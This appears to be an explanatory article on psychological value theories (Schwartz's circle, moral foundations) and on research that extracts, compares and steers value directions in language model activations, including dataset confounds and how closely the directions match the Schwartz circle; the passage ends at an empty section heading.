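# Schwartz values and moral foundations as directions in language model activations

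## Schwartz's values, moral foundations and activation directions

A value direction is a vector in a large language model's activations that researchers take to represent one human value, such as benevolence or loyalty. Researchers compare these directions to see whether values relate to one another in the model the way psychologists find they do in people. They also add a direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, and look for changes in its answers and choices. Both methods require access to a model's internals, so the work relies on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Almost all of this work dates from 2025 and 2026.

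The lists of values, and the expectations about how values relate, come from two theories in psychology. Shalom Schwartz set out his theory of basic values in 1992, and Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced moral foundations theory in 2004.

### The Schwartz circle

Schwartz defines a value as a goal that holds across situations, matters more to some people than to others, and serves as a guiding principle in life. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives values from three requirements of human survival: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the welfare of groups. Everyone faces these requirements, so he expects people in every culture to recognize the values that address them. The original theory includes ten values, which the table lists in order around a circle, so the last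 row is adjacent to the first.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group | Narrower values in the 2012 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Not split |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Not split |
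| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Not split |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Not split |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
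| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The order depends on how compatible the values are in action. Two values sit close together if one act can serve both, and far apart if pursuing one hinders the other. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, give the example of defying authority, which serves self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. They add that the order also depends on whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself (hedonism) or for society (tradition), and whether it expresses growth (universalism) or protects the self against threat (security).

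The four higher-order groups form two axes. Openness to change opposes conservation because wanting new experience and independent thought often conflicts with wanting order and the preservation of the past. Self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence because the pursuit of dominance and success relative to others conflicts with concern for their interests. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both conflicts.

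Schwartz treats the circle of values as a continuum, so the boundaries between values are a matter of convenience, and researchers can divide the circle into as many values as a study needs. The 2012 revision divides it into 19. It splits six of the ten original values and adds two at the borders: humility, between conservation and self-transcendence, and face (protecting one's public image), between self-enhancement and conservation. Some work on language models uses a list of 20. For instance, *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy from Kiesel and colleagues (2022), which adds "universalism: objectivity" to the 19.

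Schwartz and colleagues tested the circle of 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. They could distinguish all 19 statistically, and the predicted order largely held. More recently, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also recovered the 19 values and the four groups from 9,590 respondents in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*. However, universalism and benevolence had swapped places in about half of the earlier samples that Schwartz and colleagues re-examined from one questionnaire. They also warn that the gaps between values may be unequal, so two values drawn opposite each other may not be the pair in sharpest conflict.

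### The PVQ and centred scores

The standard survey for these values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short portraits of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" (hedonism), and rate how much that person is like them. Schwartz prefers this format to rating abstract words because people can recognize their values in someone else without having put those values into words. The scale runs from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), but some versions reverse it. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* reports a German short form in which 1 means "very much like me", so readers have to check the direction of the scale before comparing studies.

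The current version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values. Older versions have 40 and 21. The shorter 21-item version is less reliable, where reliability measures how well the items for one value agree with each other and has a maximum of 1. Schwartz reports an average reliability for the ten values of .57 for the 21-item version and .77 for the PVQ-RR. Even the PVQ-RR separated all 19 values in only 65 percent of 90 human samples. Neighbouring values can be hard to separate in people too, so the same difficulty in a language model does not by itself make the model unlike a human population.

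Raw PVQ answers reflect both what a person values and how readily that person agrees with any statement. Researchers therefore centre the scores. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) describes how they average the three answers for each value and then subtract the respondent's mean over all the items.

Suppose a questionnaire covered three values. Anna scores 6 on achievement, 5 on benevolence and 4 on tradition, and Ben scores 4, 3 and 2. Centring subtracts each person's mean, which is 5 for Anna and 3 for Ben, so both end up with +1, 0 and −1. They have the same priorities, but Anna uses the upper end of the scale.

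When researchers raise one value's score, centring lowers the scores of the others even if those answers stay the same. Suppose Anna's tradition score rises from 4 to 6 and her other answers don't change. Her mean rises to 5.67, so her centred achievement score drops from +1 to +0.33 and her centred benevolence score drops from 0 to −0.67. This happens because centred scores always sum to zero. With 19 values, each point that a single value gains lowers every unchanged value by about 0.05. The circle, by contrast, implies that losses should concentrate on the opposite side. Centring alone can therefore explain an even drop across the other values but not an uneven one. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

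### Moral foundations

Schwartz's values are goals that people rank, while moral foundations are concerns that people bring to judgments of right and wrong. The two partly overlap. For example, someone may value achievement without thinking an unambitious life is immoral.

Haidt and Joseph proposed five foundations. Care covers intuitions about physical and emotional damage to other people, and fairness covers intuitions about just treatment. Loyalty is about cooperating with one's own group and competing with others, and authority is about deferring to legitimate authorities and defending tradition. Sanctity, which many papers call purity, is about avoiding contamination of the body or the spirit. The word "foundation" reflects the idea that human minds come prepared to moralize these concerns and that each culture builds its own morality on top of them. Care and fairness form the individualizing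 family, which centres on protecting individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity form the binding family, which centres on holding groups together.

The theory's proponents have never insisted on exactly five foundations. Liberty has long been a candidate for a sixth, and in 2023 *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, split fairness into equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the populations that psychologists study most.) Equality is the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality is the intuition that they should get what their merit or contribution earns. Across 19 national samples, the two correlated only weakly, at .21 on average, ranging from about zero in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. A single fairness score, or a single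 fairness direction in a model, therefore combines two intuitions that people hold separately.

The same work produced the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-2. It has 36 statements, six for each of the six foundations, and respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). One equality item is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and one proportionality item is "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money". Scores for every foundation except sanctity met the usual standard for comparison between countries. Sanctity fell short because people in different countries used its items differently.

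Moral foundations vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, are short scenes in which somebody does something wrong, whereas questionnaires ask about general attitudes. Each scene is written to violate one foundation, so every text comes with a label, which makes the vignettes suitable for research on activations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) started from a set of these vignettes, wrote more, and used breaches of social convention in the same format as a control. Without the control, a supposed care direction might only represent misbehavior in general.

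### Harm, and the two families

Schein and Gray (2018) reject the idea that moral foundations are separate mental mechanisms. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, they argue that all moral judgment uses one mental template, in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable victim. People judge an act as more immoral the more it seems to fit this template. Supporters of separate foundations point to "harmless wrongs", such as consensual incest, which people condemn even though nobody is hurt. Schein and Gray reply that researchers call these acts harmless, but participants see plenty of harm in them. On their account, conservatives moralize chastity because they believe unchastity causes harm, and the foundations are labels for kinds of values.

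Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto had already replied to an earlier statement of this view on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). They grant that judgments of harm are more common than judgments based on other foundations, certainly in Western cultures, but deny that harm is all there is. They argue that the experiments test only the modest claim that harm is central, while the authors conclude that everything reduces to it. They also argue that the tests were unlikely to reveal differences between liberals and conservatives, because the samples had 79 to 111 people and political moderates were counted as conservatives. Finally, they reject the idea that foundations are isolated modules, so they don't see a sanctity violation that also looks harmful as a problem for their theory.

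In twelve studies reported in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues measured whom people regard as especially vulnerable to harm. These assumptions explained the link between political ideology and moral judgment, usually better than moral foundations did. This supports the harm account as an explanation of political disagreement. It is weaker evidence about whether sanctity or loyalty affects moral judgment independently of harm, since one predictor can outperform another without accounting for everything the other explains.

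Yu and colleagues suggest that language models could provide evidence in this dispute, with clearly separate directions for the foundations supporting pluralism and a single shared axis supporting the harm account. This inference is shaky. Schein and Gray accept that the foundations name real varieties of values, and varieties can be distinguished without assuming a separate mental mechanism for each. A model trained on human writing could easily learn to distinguish texts about betrayal from texts about desecration even if perceived harm drove every human judgment about both.

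Researchers also dispute whether the foundations sort into two families. Atari and colleagues checked how the six foundations cluster in people's answers in 19 populations and found a single cluster in 16 of them. Only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru showed two, and in Peru equality grouped with sanctity, contrary to the theory. American data did split roughly as expected. With about 205 respondents per country, the method could have missed a weak second cluster, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who treats the families as universal. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a study of 30 societies, appears to conflict with this result but addresses a different claim, that the five original foundations hold up as five factors. That could be true even where they do not sort into two families.

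The 2023 split also makes it unclear which foundations proportionality should be grouped with. Atari and colleagues found that it clustered with loyalty, authority and sanctity in their American data, and Abootorabi and colleagues group it with those three. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* instead describes it as a bridge between liberal and conservative morality.

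### How much each theory predicts

Schwartz's theory predicts how compatible any two values are from their positions on a circle, which covers 190 pairs for a list of 20 values. Abootorabi and colleagues quantify this by spacing the values evenly, with neighbours 18 degrees apart and opposites 180. The even spacing is their addition, since the 2012 paper warns about unequal gaps. The order alone is a demanding prediction, because the theory specifies one of about 60 million billion possible orders of 20 values around a circle.

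Moral foundations theory predicts far less than Schwartz's theory. Six foundations make 15 pairs. If care and equality form one family and the other four foundations form a second, seven pairs fall within a family and eight fall across families. The theory predicts that the seven will be closer, on the whole, than the eight, but it doesn't rank the pairs further or specify any opposites. Two foundations picked at random would be care and equality one time in 15. A good match to Schwartz's circle is therefore much stronger evidence than a good match to the families. A failure to match the families is also less informative, because many human populations don't match them either.

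### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network computes a result from this list and adds it to the list. The state of the list at one layer and one token is an activation, written *h*, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

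Work on value directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept, at least approximately, as a direction in activation space. If *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents benevolence, the dot product *v* · *h* (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed) measures how far an activation *h* extends along *v*. A text that is more about benevolence should score higher. The simplest way to obtain *v* is to average the activations on texts that express the value and subtract the average on texts that do not.

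Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that learns to predict a label such as "loyalty" from the activations. The probe compares a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* with a threshold, and the weights form the direction. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer.

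Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product *u* · *v* divided by the lengths of both vectors. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If the evenly spaced circle holds in a model's activations, neighbouring values should have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposite values −1. The psychologists' circle summarizes how priorities vary together across people. They never predicted that the angles between vectors in a network would follow the same pattern, which is a further hypothesis.

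Individual entries in an activation seldom mean anything on their own, because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to rewrite activations in more legible terms:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the activation *h*. The term *b* is a constant. The dictionary contains more features than *h* has dimensions, but training keeps nearly all the *f*s at zero for any one input, so a few features account for each activation. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and try to name it. Yu and colleagues also compute the cosine similarity between each feature and a moral foundation's direction, which breaks one broad direction into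 narrower parts.

Steering changes the activation while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the value direction and α is the steering strength. A positive α moves the activation towards the value, and a negative α moves it away. If *v* has length 1 and an activation scores 2 along it, steering with α = 3 raises the score to 5 and leaves the scores along all perpendicular directions unchanged at that layer. Later layers compute from *h*′ instead of *h*, so the change can affect anything that depends on it, including other values. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model behaves as before when the vector is no longer added.

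The effect of a given α depends on the length of the activation. Adding a vector of length 5 to an activation of length 10 is a drastic intervention, while adding it to an activation of length 500 changes that activation by only one percent. Activation lengths differ between models and between layers, so some studies state the strength as a fraction of the usual activation length. Unlike a probe, steering can show that a direction causally affects the model's behaviour, by testing whether adding it changes the model's answers. That alone does not settle whether the direction represents the value or something that merely accompanies it in the texts.

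## How a value direction is extracted

Researchers can find a value direction by subtracting the average activation for one set of texts from the average for a contrasting set. They have to choose the texts, how to reduce each text to one activation, whether to rescale the result, and which layer to use. Studies of the same value differ on almost every choice, so two vectors with the same label, such as "benevolence" or "care", may not represent the same thing.

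### From texts to a vector

One set of texts, *A*, expresses the value, and the other, *B*, does not. Running the unmodified model on a text (a forward pass) produces an activation for every token at every layer, but the subtraction needs a single activation per text.

Yu and colleagues use the activation of the last token, as do Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *The Straight and Narrow*. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, but it also reflects how the text happens to end. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over all the tokens of a response, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages them over a whole sentence. Averaging reduces the effect of the ending but includes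 many tokens that have nothing to do with the value.

The difference in means at a given layer is then

*v* = (1/|*A*|) Σ *h*(*a*) − (1/|*B*|) Σ *h*(*b*)

where *h*(*a*) is the activation for a text *a* in *A*, *h*(*b*) is the activation for a text *b* in *B*, and |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of texts. When researchers steer with this vector, they often call the method contrastive activation addition (CAA).

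Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers. Texts that express benevolence average (2, 1, 0), and the contrasting texts average (1, 1, 1). Then

*v* = (2, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, −1)

The middle entry is 0 because both sets have the same average there. If the middle number encodes sentence length, for example, length has cancelled out.

The length of *v* is √(1² + 0² + 1²) = 1.414, and dividing by it gives the unit vector (0.707, 0, −0.707). A new text with the activation (0.5, 2, 1) has a score along this vector of

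0.5 × 0.707 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 0.707 = −0.354

On the same scale the benevolent texts average 1.414 and the contrasting texts average 0, so the new text scores below even the contrasting texts. Steering with a strength of 2 gives

(0.5, 2, 1) + 2 × (0.707, 0, −0.707) = (1.914, 2, −0.414)

The score rises by exactly 2, to 1.646, and the middle number does not change. A strength of 1.77 would have reached the benevolent average. Anything stronger pushes the activation past that average, and a large enough strength pushes it into a region that no ordinary text produces.

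Abootorabi and colleagues rescale the difference vector to length 1 before steering, as do Yu and colleagues, while Han and colleagues add the raw difference. Han and colleagues settle on a strength of 4 for one model, and Abootorabi and colleagues get the best accuracy at 15 to 20 for another. These strengths are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

Each layer has its own vector, so researchers must also choose a layer. Some look for the layer where the two sets are easiest to tell apart. Abootorabi and colleagues combine the distance between the sets with the accuracy of a linear probe, which selects layer 15 for CAA on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Hu and colleagues use layer 17 of a Llama-3.1 model. At that layer, a probe sorts sentences into ten classes (virtue and vice for each of five foundations) with 65.6 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

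Others choose the layer by the effect of steering. Han and colleagues steer at each layer with strengths from 1 to 10 and keep the layer with the highest average score on the PVQ. They then use the largest strength that lowers the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than five points. Yu and colleagues choose their steering layer by how regularly the model's MFQ-2 answers respond to steering. If researchers tune the layer on a questionnaire, the effect on that questionnaire will look larger than at a layer fixed in advance, so results on other tests are better evidence.

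### What the contrast puts into the vector

Subtraction removes what the two sets have in common on average and leaves every average difference between them in the vector, including differences unrelated to the value.

A sentence about a man kicking a dog should score high on Yu and colleagues' care direction but low on Hu and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues contrast scenes of care violations, which would include this one, with scenes of people breaking social conventions. Hu and colleagues would count the sentence as a vice and subtract it from sentences about kindness. The first direction represents care as a subject of moral concern, and the second represents kind as opposed to cruel behaviour.

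The table lists the five main datasets.

| Study | Texts for the value | Contrasting texts | Size | Who or what wrote and labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abootorabi and colleagues | Answers that fit one of 20 Schwartz values | "Neutral" answers to the same questions | 26,428 items | People wrote most of the fitting answers and crowdworkers labelled them; a language model wrote most of the neutral answers |
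| Han and colleagues | Responses that express one of ten Schwartz values | Responses that do not express it | Responses to 26,334 user queries | The model under study wrote them; GPT-4o-mini labelled them |
| Yu and colleagues | Scenes that violate one of five foundations | Breaches of social convention | 1,325 scenes | Psychologists wrote the original scenes and GPT-5-mini wrote the rest; experts checked the labels |
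| Hu and colleagues | Virtuous endings to a sentence | Vicious endings to the same sentence | 15,222 samples | Gemini 3 Pro wrote them; the labels come from moral dictionaries |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Sentences about one of six foundations | Matched neutral sentences | 240 pairs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them from hand-written examples; automatic filters and a language model screened them |

**Value-aligned versus neutral answers.** Abootorabi and colleagues take most of their material from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of 9,324 arguments from sources such as political discussions, religious texts and newspaper editorials. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument with the values behind it. Abootorabi and colleagues turn an argument's conclusion into a question and use the supporting premise as the value-aligned answer. Google's Gemma 4 then writes the contrasting answer using one of six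 strategies, such as questioning the cost, citing a counterexample, warning of side effects or disputing the premise.

All six strategies are ways of objecting, although Abootorabi and colleagues call these answers value-neutral. The vector may therefore point partly from objecting towards supporting, whatever the value. It may also point from machine writing towards human writing, because the value-neutral answers are generated and the others are human. Writing style is an unlikely explanation for the main results, since the two kinds of answer have similar lengths (26.8 and 22.2 tokens on average) and the results held up after Gemma paraphrased the questions and both answers. But paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it cannot remove the contrast between support and objection. The researchers also checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. Most of the failures still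 expressed the value or differed too little from the human answer.

The labels also overlap. The 9,324 arguments yield 25,517 items, so a typical argument is labeled with two or three values. If two values share many arguments, their vectors will be similar for that reason alone, and values that are close on the Schwartz circle probably share the most. When Abootorabi and colleagues tested a version in which about half of the items had a single label, the match with the circle weakened but did not disappear.

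The other 911 items come from ValueBench, which compiles 44 psychological questionnaires and tests. Gemini 3 Flash assigned each item to the closest Schwartz value. The dataset has 3,018 items for personal security but only 296 for hedonism, so Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 per value and held out a tenth for testing. For moral foundations, they applied the same procedure to 1,200 Reddit posts, 200 per foundation, and kept only posts on which at least three trained annotators fully agreed.

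Han and colleagues compare answers that express a value with answers that don't. The model under study answers questions that people have put to chatbots, drawn from two public collections, ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether each answer expresses the value. They do this once with no instruction and once with an instruction to prioritize the value, which gives two vectors per value. The advantage is that the vectors come from text the model itself produces, in the kind of conversation it normally has.

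The disadvantage is that the answers in the two sets come from different questions. Answers about weddings and religious holidays will express tradition more often than answers about spreadsheets, so a tradition vector may partly represent weddings and holidays. Han and colleagues argue that averaging over many varied questions reduces noise from individual prompts. Averaging does reduce accidental differences, but it does not remove a topic that regularly occurs with a value.

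Yu and colleagues expanded the moral foundations vignettes to between 216 and 242 one-sentence scenes per category. To get a vector for a foundation, they subtract the activations for social convention scenes from the activations for that foundation's scenes, which keeps misbehavior in general out of the vector. In some analyses they subtract the activations for the other foundations instead, so the care vector, for example, represents what distinguishes care from foundations such as loyalty rather than from bad manners.

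They checked the scenes for differences in length and sentiment and concluded that the foundations do not share a single negative tone. The figures support that conclusion, but scenes for some foundations differ from the convention scenes in length or sentiment. The loyalty scenes average 14.7 words and the convention scenes 11.9, a gap of well over one standard deviation, so the loyalty vector could carry some information about length. The authority scenes are more negative in tone than the convention scenes, so the authority vector could carry some information about sentiment.

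Hu and colleagues contrast virtue with vice using pairs of sentences that begin the same way and end differently. One pair begins "At the animal shelter," and continues either with "I expressed my compassion by volunteering to help them" or with a clause about apathy and ignoring the animals. The researchers told Gemini to match the endings in length and grammar. These pairs control for topic better than any of the other datasets, but each sample has to include a word from a dictionary of moral terms, which ties the vector to particular words. The virtuous endings are also mostly pleasant and the vicious ones mostly unpleasant, so part of every vector may be plain sentiment.

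Hu and colleagues took the labels from dictionaries and did no large-scale human check of them. The Chinese dictionary lists a phrase for incorruptible officials under loyalty, where English speakers would expect fairness, and lists a public demonstration as a vice against authority. A Chinese loyalty vector and an English one can therefore differ because of the dictionaries, even if the model represents loyalty the same way in both languages.

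Reblitz-Richardson pairs each of 40 moral sentences per foundation with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. There are six foundations because liberty has its own set of sentences. Since the contrast is always with neutral sentences, all six directions can share a component for moral content in general. If the directions for care and authority are similar, that may only reflect this shared component.

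### Probe weights and matched contexts

Reblitz-Richardson uses the weights of a linear probe, rescaled to length 1, as the direction instead of a difference in means. He trains the probe to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones. A probe's weights can differ from the difference in means even on the same texts, because it is trained to separate the two sets rather than to describe how they differ.

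Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is the value signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The two sets of activations differ on average only in the first number, so the difference in means points along (1, 0). But a probe can remove the noise by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights will point along (1, −1). The probe's direction classifies better than the difference in means, but it is a worse steering vector because steering along it also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to the value.

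A probe trained on a small dataset can be accurate without finding a meaningful direction. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes for his smaller models has 2,049 parameters but only 64 training sentences, so many different directions separate the two sets of sentences perfectly. He therefore resamples the training pairs 200 times, retrains the probe each time, and checks whether the new direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. This test is useful but lenient, because a resample contains about 63 percent of the original pairs on average, which guarantees some agreement. Two probes trained on entirely separate sentences would probably agree less.

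Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) also use probe weights in their method, ConVA, but *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* is mainly concerned with the texts used to train the probe. They first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote a value and 100 that resist it. For security, the supporting sentences were full of words such as "digital", "online" and "financial", which hardly appeared in the opposing sentences. GPT-4o had often written about computer security, so a probe trained on these sentences would learn to detect that topic.

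To correct this, Jin and colleagues control the context of each pair:

1. GPT-4o writes 100 varied texts that express the value. Half are in the first person and half in the third, and half are statements and half questions.
2. For each text, GPT-4o writes a counterpart in which the person acts in the opposite way, with the setting, pronouns and sentence structure as close to the original as possible.
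3. A linear probe learns to tell the two sets apart at each layer, by fitting *P*(*h*) = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *P* is the probability that an activation *h* expresses the value.
4. The value direction is *v* = *w* / ‖*w*‖, the probe's weights divided by their length.

Jin and colleagues compared the 25 most frequent words in the two security sets. The sets shared three of these words with the simple prompts and 17 with matched contexts, including "financial" and "family". With matched contexts, the words found only in the supporting texts were words like "safe" and "peace". Three people also rated 200 sampled texts across the ten values and found 95 to 99 percent suitable.

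Even when the contexts match, what counts as the opposite of a value is still open. Words found only in the texts opposing security include "freely" and "unpredictability", which are close to self-direction and stimulation. GPT-4o may therefore have written some of the conflicts in Schwartz's theory into the training texts, in which case finding them in the vectors would prove little. The effect cannot have been overwhelming, because the security and self-direction vectors in Llama-2-7b-chat were similar rather than opposed.

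Jin and colleagues also checked which tokens each vector makes more likely when the model converts it into words. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these include "perseverance" and "persistence" for achievement, and "indulge" and "treats" for hedonism. The results for power are much less clear, and include "politician" but also "however", "lifetime" and a programming term. On one Qwen model, using only 80 percent of the pairs made no difference to how well the vectors for hedonism and stimulation worked, but it reduced the success rate for achievement and power by 13 to 40 percent. A hundred pairs may therefore be close to the minimum for some values.

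### Directions from SAE features

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to keep only the features that concern a value. Yu and colleagues start with the difference in means between a foundation and the social conventions. They take the ten SAE features most similar to it, add their directions and rescale the sum to length 1.

The advantage of using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features is that people can inspect them. Yu and colleagues found the passages that activate each feature most strongly among 50,000 web documents, had GPT-5.1 describe them, and checked the descriptions by hand. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the care features include separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. But the features are selected by their similarity to the original vector, so if that vector contains sentence length or sentiment, features for those can be among the ten selected.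 The SAE for this model has about 131,000 features, and the method will always find ten that are most similar, even if the similarity is weak.

Sparse activation steering (SAS), one of the methods that Abootorabi and colleagues test, uses the SAE to convert the activations for value-aligned and neutral answers into features, then subtracts the neutral average from the value-aligned one. It drops rarely active features, as well as those that both kinds of answer activate, which should remove much of the topic the answers share. During steering, SAS adds the remaining features and converts the result back into an activation. An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, so SAS also restores the part lost in conversion.

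Both methods depend on the features an SAE learned from its training text. If no feature corresponds to humility, a humility direction has to be built from related features, or the method misses it. The methods also work only on models with a published SAE.

### Vectors optimized for the output

All the methods so far start from differences between activations. Other methods start from the answer researchers want and search for a vector that makes the model more likely to give it. Abootorabi and colleagues call the two groups distribution-driven and behavior-centric. The terms used here are activation-difference and output-optimized methods.

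The simplest output-optimized method is optimization steering (OPT). It starts with some vector *v*, adds it to the activations, and adjusts it step by step to reduce the loss

*L*(*v*) = − Σ log *P*ᵥ(*c*⁺) − Σ log(1 − *P*ᵥ(*c*⁻))

Here *P*ᵥ is the probability that the steered model assigns to an answer, *c*⁺ is the value-aligned answer, and *c*⁻ is the contrasting one. The loss falls when the aligned answer becomes more likely and the contrasting answer less likely. Training changes only *v*, not the model's weights.

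Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) trains the vector on pairs of answers so that adding it makes the model favour the aligned answer and subtracting it makes the model favour the other. COLD-Steer calculates how one small training step on the aligned answers would shift the activations and uses that shift as the vector, without permanently changing the weights.

These methods do not necessarily find the direction that distinguishes benevolent texts from others. In the earlier model with three numbers, suppose the later layers favour the benevolent answer in proportion to the first number plus three times the second. Steering with a strength of 1 along the difference in means, (0.707, 0, −0.707), raises this total by 0.707. The best vector of the same length, (0.316, 0.949, 0), raises it by 3.16, more than four times as much. But this vector points mainly along the second number,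 which does not differ between benevolent and contrasting texts and might encode a general tendency to agree with the question. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.22.

Activation-difference methods can have the opposite problem and include parts of the activation that have no effect on the answer. In the example, the later layers don't use the third number, but the difference in means gives it as much weight as the first.

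Some methods do not add a fixed vector at all. SphericalSteer uses the difference in means but rotates the activation towards it, which leaves the activation's length unchanged. ODESteer trains a nonlinear classifier and moves the activation in small steps towards the value-aligned side, so the direction can change along the way. To compare all of these methods, Abootorabi and colleagues measure the average change that each one causes:

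*v* = average of (*h* after steering − *h* before steering)

This recovers exactly the vector that OPT and BiPO add. It is a simplification for SphericalSteer and ODESteer, because the change they make differs from one activation to the next.

The comparison shows that successful steering is weak evidence of what a vector represents. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, OPT made the model choose the value-aligned answer 9.6 percentage points more often and CAA 11.7 points more often, but only the CAA vectors had a statistically significant correlation with the Schwartz circle.

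## Whether the Schwartz circle appears among the directions

If a language model arranges values as people do, its directions for benevolence and universalism should point roughly the same way, and its directions for self-direction and conformity should diverge. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this for 20 values with seven steering methods. Vectors from activation-difference methods matched the Schwartz circle moderately well, while vectors from output-optimized methods hardly matched it at all. A moderate match could also arise without a circle in the model.

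### The test on 20 directions

The test has five steps:

1. The researchers extract one direction for each of the 20 values.
2. They subtract the average of the 20 directions from each one, a step called mean-centring, and rescale the results to length 1.
3. They compute the cosine similarity of every pair of values, which gives 190 numbers.
4. They list the similarities that an evenly spaced circle predicts for the same pairs, from 0.95 for neighbours through 0 for values five steps apart to −1 for opposites.
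5. They compare the two lists using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the similarities, so opposite values don't need a cosine of −1 to fit the circle, as long as they are less similar than other pairs.

Centring changes what the cosines mean. Suppose there were only two values, with directions (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so they point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. The first coordinate might represent the difference between supporting and objecting, which all the contrasts in this dataset share. Removing it makes sense when comparing how values differ from one another, but a negative cosine after centring only means that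 two values are less alike than average. Abootorabi and colleagues steer with the uncentred vectors, which can point nearly the same way even when their centred versions are opposites.

The table shows the rank correlations for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | Type | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering (SAS) | Activation-difference | 0.51 | 0.33 |
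| Difference in means (CAA) | Activation-difference | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation-difference | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Activation-difference | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | Output-optimized | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Output-optimized | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Output-optimized | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Raw activations | No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |

None of the correlations for output-optimized methods is statistically significant. The ordinary linear correlation for SAS, the best result, is also 0.51, so even there the ideal circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity between pairs.

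The low scores for output-optimized vectors have two possible explanations. The vectors may represent something other than the value, such as a tendency to agree. Or many different vectors may produce the right answer, so training finds a largely arbitrary one for each value, and the resulting noise hides any order. Training two vectors for the same value on separate samples would help distinguish these explanations, because arbitrary vectors would not resemble each other.

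As a baseline, the researchers average the raw activations for each value's aligned answers without subtracting those for the contrasting answers. The resulting correlation is 0.22, which suggests that the subtraction brings out structure that is only faintly visible in the raw activations.

However, this comparison may not be fair. Abootorabi and colleagues also report a separation score, which is the average cosine similarity within families, such as the two kinds of benevolence, minus the average between opposing groups. The score is 0.39 for difference in means but only 0.0009 for raw activations. A score that small suggests that they did not centre the raw activations, which would then all point in nearly the same direction. If so, centring may account for part of the rise from 0.22 to 0.46.

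### Instruction tuning, size and model family

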